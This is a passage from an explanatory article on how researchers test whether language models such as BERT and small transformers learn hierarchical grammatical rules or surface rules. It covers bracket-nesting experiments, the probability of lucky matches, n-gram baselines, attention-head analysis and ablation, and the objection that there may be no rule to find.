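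This doesn't show that every linear learner would fail. Reali and Christiansen also tested a model of three-word sequences and a neural network, and Kam and colleagues didn't repeat those tests. *Statistical learning of complex questions* later reported that a linear model using word order and meaning could produce grammatical questions of this kind without having encountered any. So even when a model has to write the questions itself, getting them right doesn't prove that it uses a hierarchical rule.

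### A rule that appears only in the test

The third rule for "any" fitted the training sentences, but in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found networks that followed a rule in the test even though their training data contradicted it.

The task was to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string with $n$ symbols. The two competing rules are:

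- **Counting rule:** accept if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **Nesting rule:** accept if $o(n) = c(n)$ and $o(j) \geq c(j)$ for every $j$.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, on strings that satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like `(())`, or neither, like `(())))`. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these kinds. The test had 1,000 strings like `())(`, with equal numbers of each bracket but incorrect nesting, so they all satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

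Eighteen one-layer networks did neither. They accepted exactly the test strings that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones and would have limited their accuracy to 75%.

About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks rejected about 55% of them. That figure alone would look like guessing, or like a mixture of the two expected rules. Li and colleagues found the pattern by comparing the networks' answers string by string, which showed that the 18 networks answered almost identically.

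Li and colleagues explain the first-symbol rule as a leftover from early training, which the networks learned to override on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Weight decay keeps a network's weights small and tends to remove parts it doesn't need, but all 18 networks were trained without it. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to follow the first-symbol rule at some point in training, which fits the explanation, but Li and colleagues could check individual answers at only five saved stages.

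These 18 networks used a different rule on the test from the one that let them pass in training, so researchers can't tell from the test answers what the networks learned from the training data. Researchers therefore can't limit their list of rival rules to those that fit the training data. Nobody knows how often this mismatch occurs in large pretrained models. In this experiment, it occurred only in the simplest networks and never with weight decay.

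### How likely is a lucky match?

Warstadt and Bowman accept that their design can't eliminate every rival, but they argue that repeated success makes a coincidence unlikely. Suppose that BERT always follows some surface rule, and that this rule is equally likely to produce any of the four possible labellings of a test pair. It then has a one in four chance of matching the grammatical rule by accident. The probability of a match in at least three of four phenomena is

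$$4\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^3\left(\frac{3}{4}\right) + \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \frac{12}{256} + \frac{1}{256} = \frac{13}{256} \approx 5\%$$

BERT followed the grammatical rule in three of the four: questions, reflexive pronouns and the tense of an embedded verb.

The assumption of equal chances is doubtful because the classifier's rule has to fit the training labels. In the question task, those labels separate good English from bad, and bad English looks similar in training and test. For example, both unacceptable questions contain "who going". A classifier that reacted to odd word sequences would probably match the grammatical rule more than a quarter of the time, while one that followed a linear rule the test was built to exclude would have no chance of matching it.

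A bigger problem is that the sentences are not independent of one another. They all combine a main clause with a relative clause that begins with "who" or "that". In the three successful tasks, a linear rule about a word next to "who" or "that" labels every printed example correctly.

| Task | Linear rule | Sentences labelled 1 | Sentences labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The word after "who" is a verb with a tense | "who is" | "who going" |
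| Embedded tense | The word after "who" is in the past tense | "who sang" | "who sings" |
| Reflexives | The noun before "that" matches the pronoun | "boy that", "himself" | "boy that", "themselves" |

The extra questions with "who went" don't exclude the first of these rules, because "went" has a tense too. No such rule can separate the two training sentences in the "any" task, where BERT failed, because both begin "Kids who saw" and so have the same words next to "who".

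This pattern in the printed examples shows that relying on the words around "who" and "that" could by itself account for all three successes, but it isn't evidence that BERT used these rules. The next table shows how much the result depends on the two assumptions. Its last column gives the extreme case, in which a match in one task guarantees a match in all of them.

| Chance of a match in one task | At least three matches, independent tasks | At least three matches, fully dependent tasks |
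|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% |

Even if the 5% were right, it would be the probability of getting this many matches if BERT uses surface rules, not the probability that BERT uses them. Suppose that surface rules and a real grammatical preference are equally likely beforehand, and that a model with the preference would succeed in at least three tasks 80% of the time. After the three successes, the probability of surface rules is about 6% if the probability of lucky matches is 5%, but about 28% if it is 31%. The successes do count against surface rules, but nobody can say precisely how much.

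### Excluding rivals by name

A more reliable approach is to name a rival rule and test the model on sentences where that rule gives the wrong answer, as Kam and colleagues did. This is fairly easy with generated data, because a program can label every sentence by each rival rule and list those where its label differs from the grammatical one. If there are none, researchers need a new template. In the tense task, "The critic who the lady praised sings arias" would work, because the word after "who" is no longer the embedded verb.

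Researchers can also check a whole class of rival rules at once with a model that can use only rules of that class. Yang and colleagues trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four, on the same text as their transformers. These are the models' scores on PoSH-Bench after the researchers removed the direct evidence from the training text. Guessing gives 50%.

| Words of text | Questions, transformer | Questions, 5-gram | Reflexives, transformer | Reflexives, 5-gram |
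|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 60.7% | 52.8% | 45.3% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 56.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 56.9% | 65.1% | 43.1% |

On questions, the 5-gram models did better than the transformers at every size. When the direct evidence was left in, the 5-gram models did slightly worse, so the ranking isn't stable. Either way, the transformers' small lead over guessing isn't evidence that they use phrase structure, since a model limited to five-word sequences can do as well. The results on reflexives are more convincing, because the transformers improved with more text while the 5-gram models stayed below 50%.

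Testing unrelated phenomena also helps if the tasks have little in common. Changing the sentence format helps more than changing the grammatical topic within the same format, and changing the language helps even more. These comparisons can also provide evidence against a general preference for structural rules. After training on 50 million words without the direct evidence, the transformers in PoSH-Bench scored 85% on the rules for contracting "want to" to "wanna" and 72% on the rules about which clauses a question word can be moved out of, but only 54% on yes/no questions, the phenomenon that started the debate. If the models had a general preference for structural rules, it helped little with yes/no questions.

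### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of a rule in a network's internal workings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) states that detecting generalisation failures is still a significant challenge for these methods, but Li and colleagues had some success with their small networks.

Li and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much information each position takes from other positions. They examined the weights each head assigned at the end of a string, using only strings of kinds found in training. A position counts as a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point. They called a head hierarchical if its weights separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

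Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the badly nested test strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head, so the method missed them.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict the behaviour of networks they had not used to fit the predictor. The score in the next table is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. "Settings" means depth and weight decay, but the predictor based on settings alone also used the number of heads per layer.

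| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If researchers have already tested similar networks, they don't need to look inside a new one, because its settings predict its behaviour better than its attention does. Attention becomes useful when the settings are new.

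The method also worked to some extent on English questions. Li and colleagues checked 79 transformers that differed only in their random starting points for an attention head that put more than 20% of its attention weight on the main auxiliary just before the question began. Their figures imply that 45 of the 59 networks with such a head favoured the hierarchical rule in the test, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. The difference is real, but the presence or absence of the head would not reliably predict which rule a single network favoured.

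To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues gave every position equal weight, a form of ablation (disabling part of a network to see what changes). In the bracket task, the effect depended on the type of head. Some hierarchical heads always gave more weight to violations, while others did so only if the whole string ended with too many closing brackets. The presence of either type predicted the nesting rule about equally well. But after the ablation, networks with the first type rejected fewer badly nested strings, while networks with the second type rejected more. The second type had therefore been interfering with the rule that its presence predicted.

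In the question task, flattening the weights of the relevant heads changed the results by less than one percentage point on average.

Prediction and ablation can give different results because a head may be a by-product of the training that led to the rule, and so predict the rule without helping to apply it. Other parts of the network may also compensate when researchers disable a head. Li and colleagues suspect this happens in the bracket task, since flattening all the weights barely affected accuracy on familiar strings but had large effects on the test strings. An ablation run only on familiar sentences could therefore miss a part that matters in the test.

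Li and colleagues' method still requires researchers to name the rival rules. It predicts which of several known rules a network will follow, and Li and colleagues identified those rules from the test answers of hundreds of networks. The method also can't distinguish the first-symbol networks from the one-layer networks that count, because neither group has any hierarchical heads.

In larger models, ablation results have matched observations more closely. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, studied six pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The models saw ten labelled examples and then judged whether a new sentence fitted the same grammar. Some grammars were ordinary English, Italian and Japanese ones, while others used rules based on position, such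 as making "doesn't" the fifth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

The most influential one percent of the models' internal units overlapped much more between two ordinary grammars than between an ordinary grammar and a positional one. Disabling the units for ordinary grammars damaged judgements about those grammars more than disabling the units for positional ones did, and vice versa. Many of the same units also mattered for sentences made of invented words, so the result doesn't depend entirely on familiar vocabulary.

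This is good evidence that the models handle the two sets of tasks differently, but weaker evidence that they rely on phrase structure for one set. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made the incorrect sentences for the ordinary grammars by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject this sentence because "chapter a" is an unlikely word pair. Kam and colleagues found that this kind of cue explained the earlier success on questions.

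### Whether there is a rule to find

Several rules can fit a model's answers, but Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) raise the more basic objection in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that there may be no rule at all. In their view, people know a language as a large network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function. A construction can have open slots, but what fits a slot depends on meaning, context, frequency and similarity to familiar examples. For instance, the slot before "ago" usually holds a period of time, but people also understand "three rest stops ago".

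If people's knowledge of grammar is itself stronger for common verbs than for rare ones, a model that shows the same pattern has not necessarily failed to learn the grammar. An intermediate linguistic bias score might then reflect a generalisation that is stronger for some words than for others, in which case the question of which of two rules the model follows would have no answer.

The objection is strongest against tests such as COGS, which require one exact formula for every sentence, and weaker against MSGS. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions behave almost like rules, and the choice of auxiliary in a yes/no question is a good candidate. Adult speakers don't move the wrong auxiliary just because a verb is rare. The MSGS experiment also doesn't depend on any theory of how people mentally represent language. It tests whether a classifier's answers change with the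 main verb or with the word "the", and this can be measured even if the classifier has learned nothing that should be called a rule.

Networks trained on ambiguous data often fall into distinct groups, as they did in the bracket task, and supporters of rules might point to this. But the match with the nesting rule was usually approximate. Of the 270 networks, 66 followed the counting rule on every test string. Only three followed the nesting rule on every one, even though brackets, unlike English, have exact rules by design.

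Researchers can keep the test and account for the objection by reporting scores separately for common and rare verbs, and for test sentences that are more or less similar to the training sentences. If a model follows a general rule, and the controls show that it can handle the words and templates, these scores should be about equal. If they fall steadily as the sentences become less familiar, the description that Weissweiler and colleagues propose fits the model better than either rule does.
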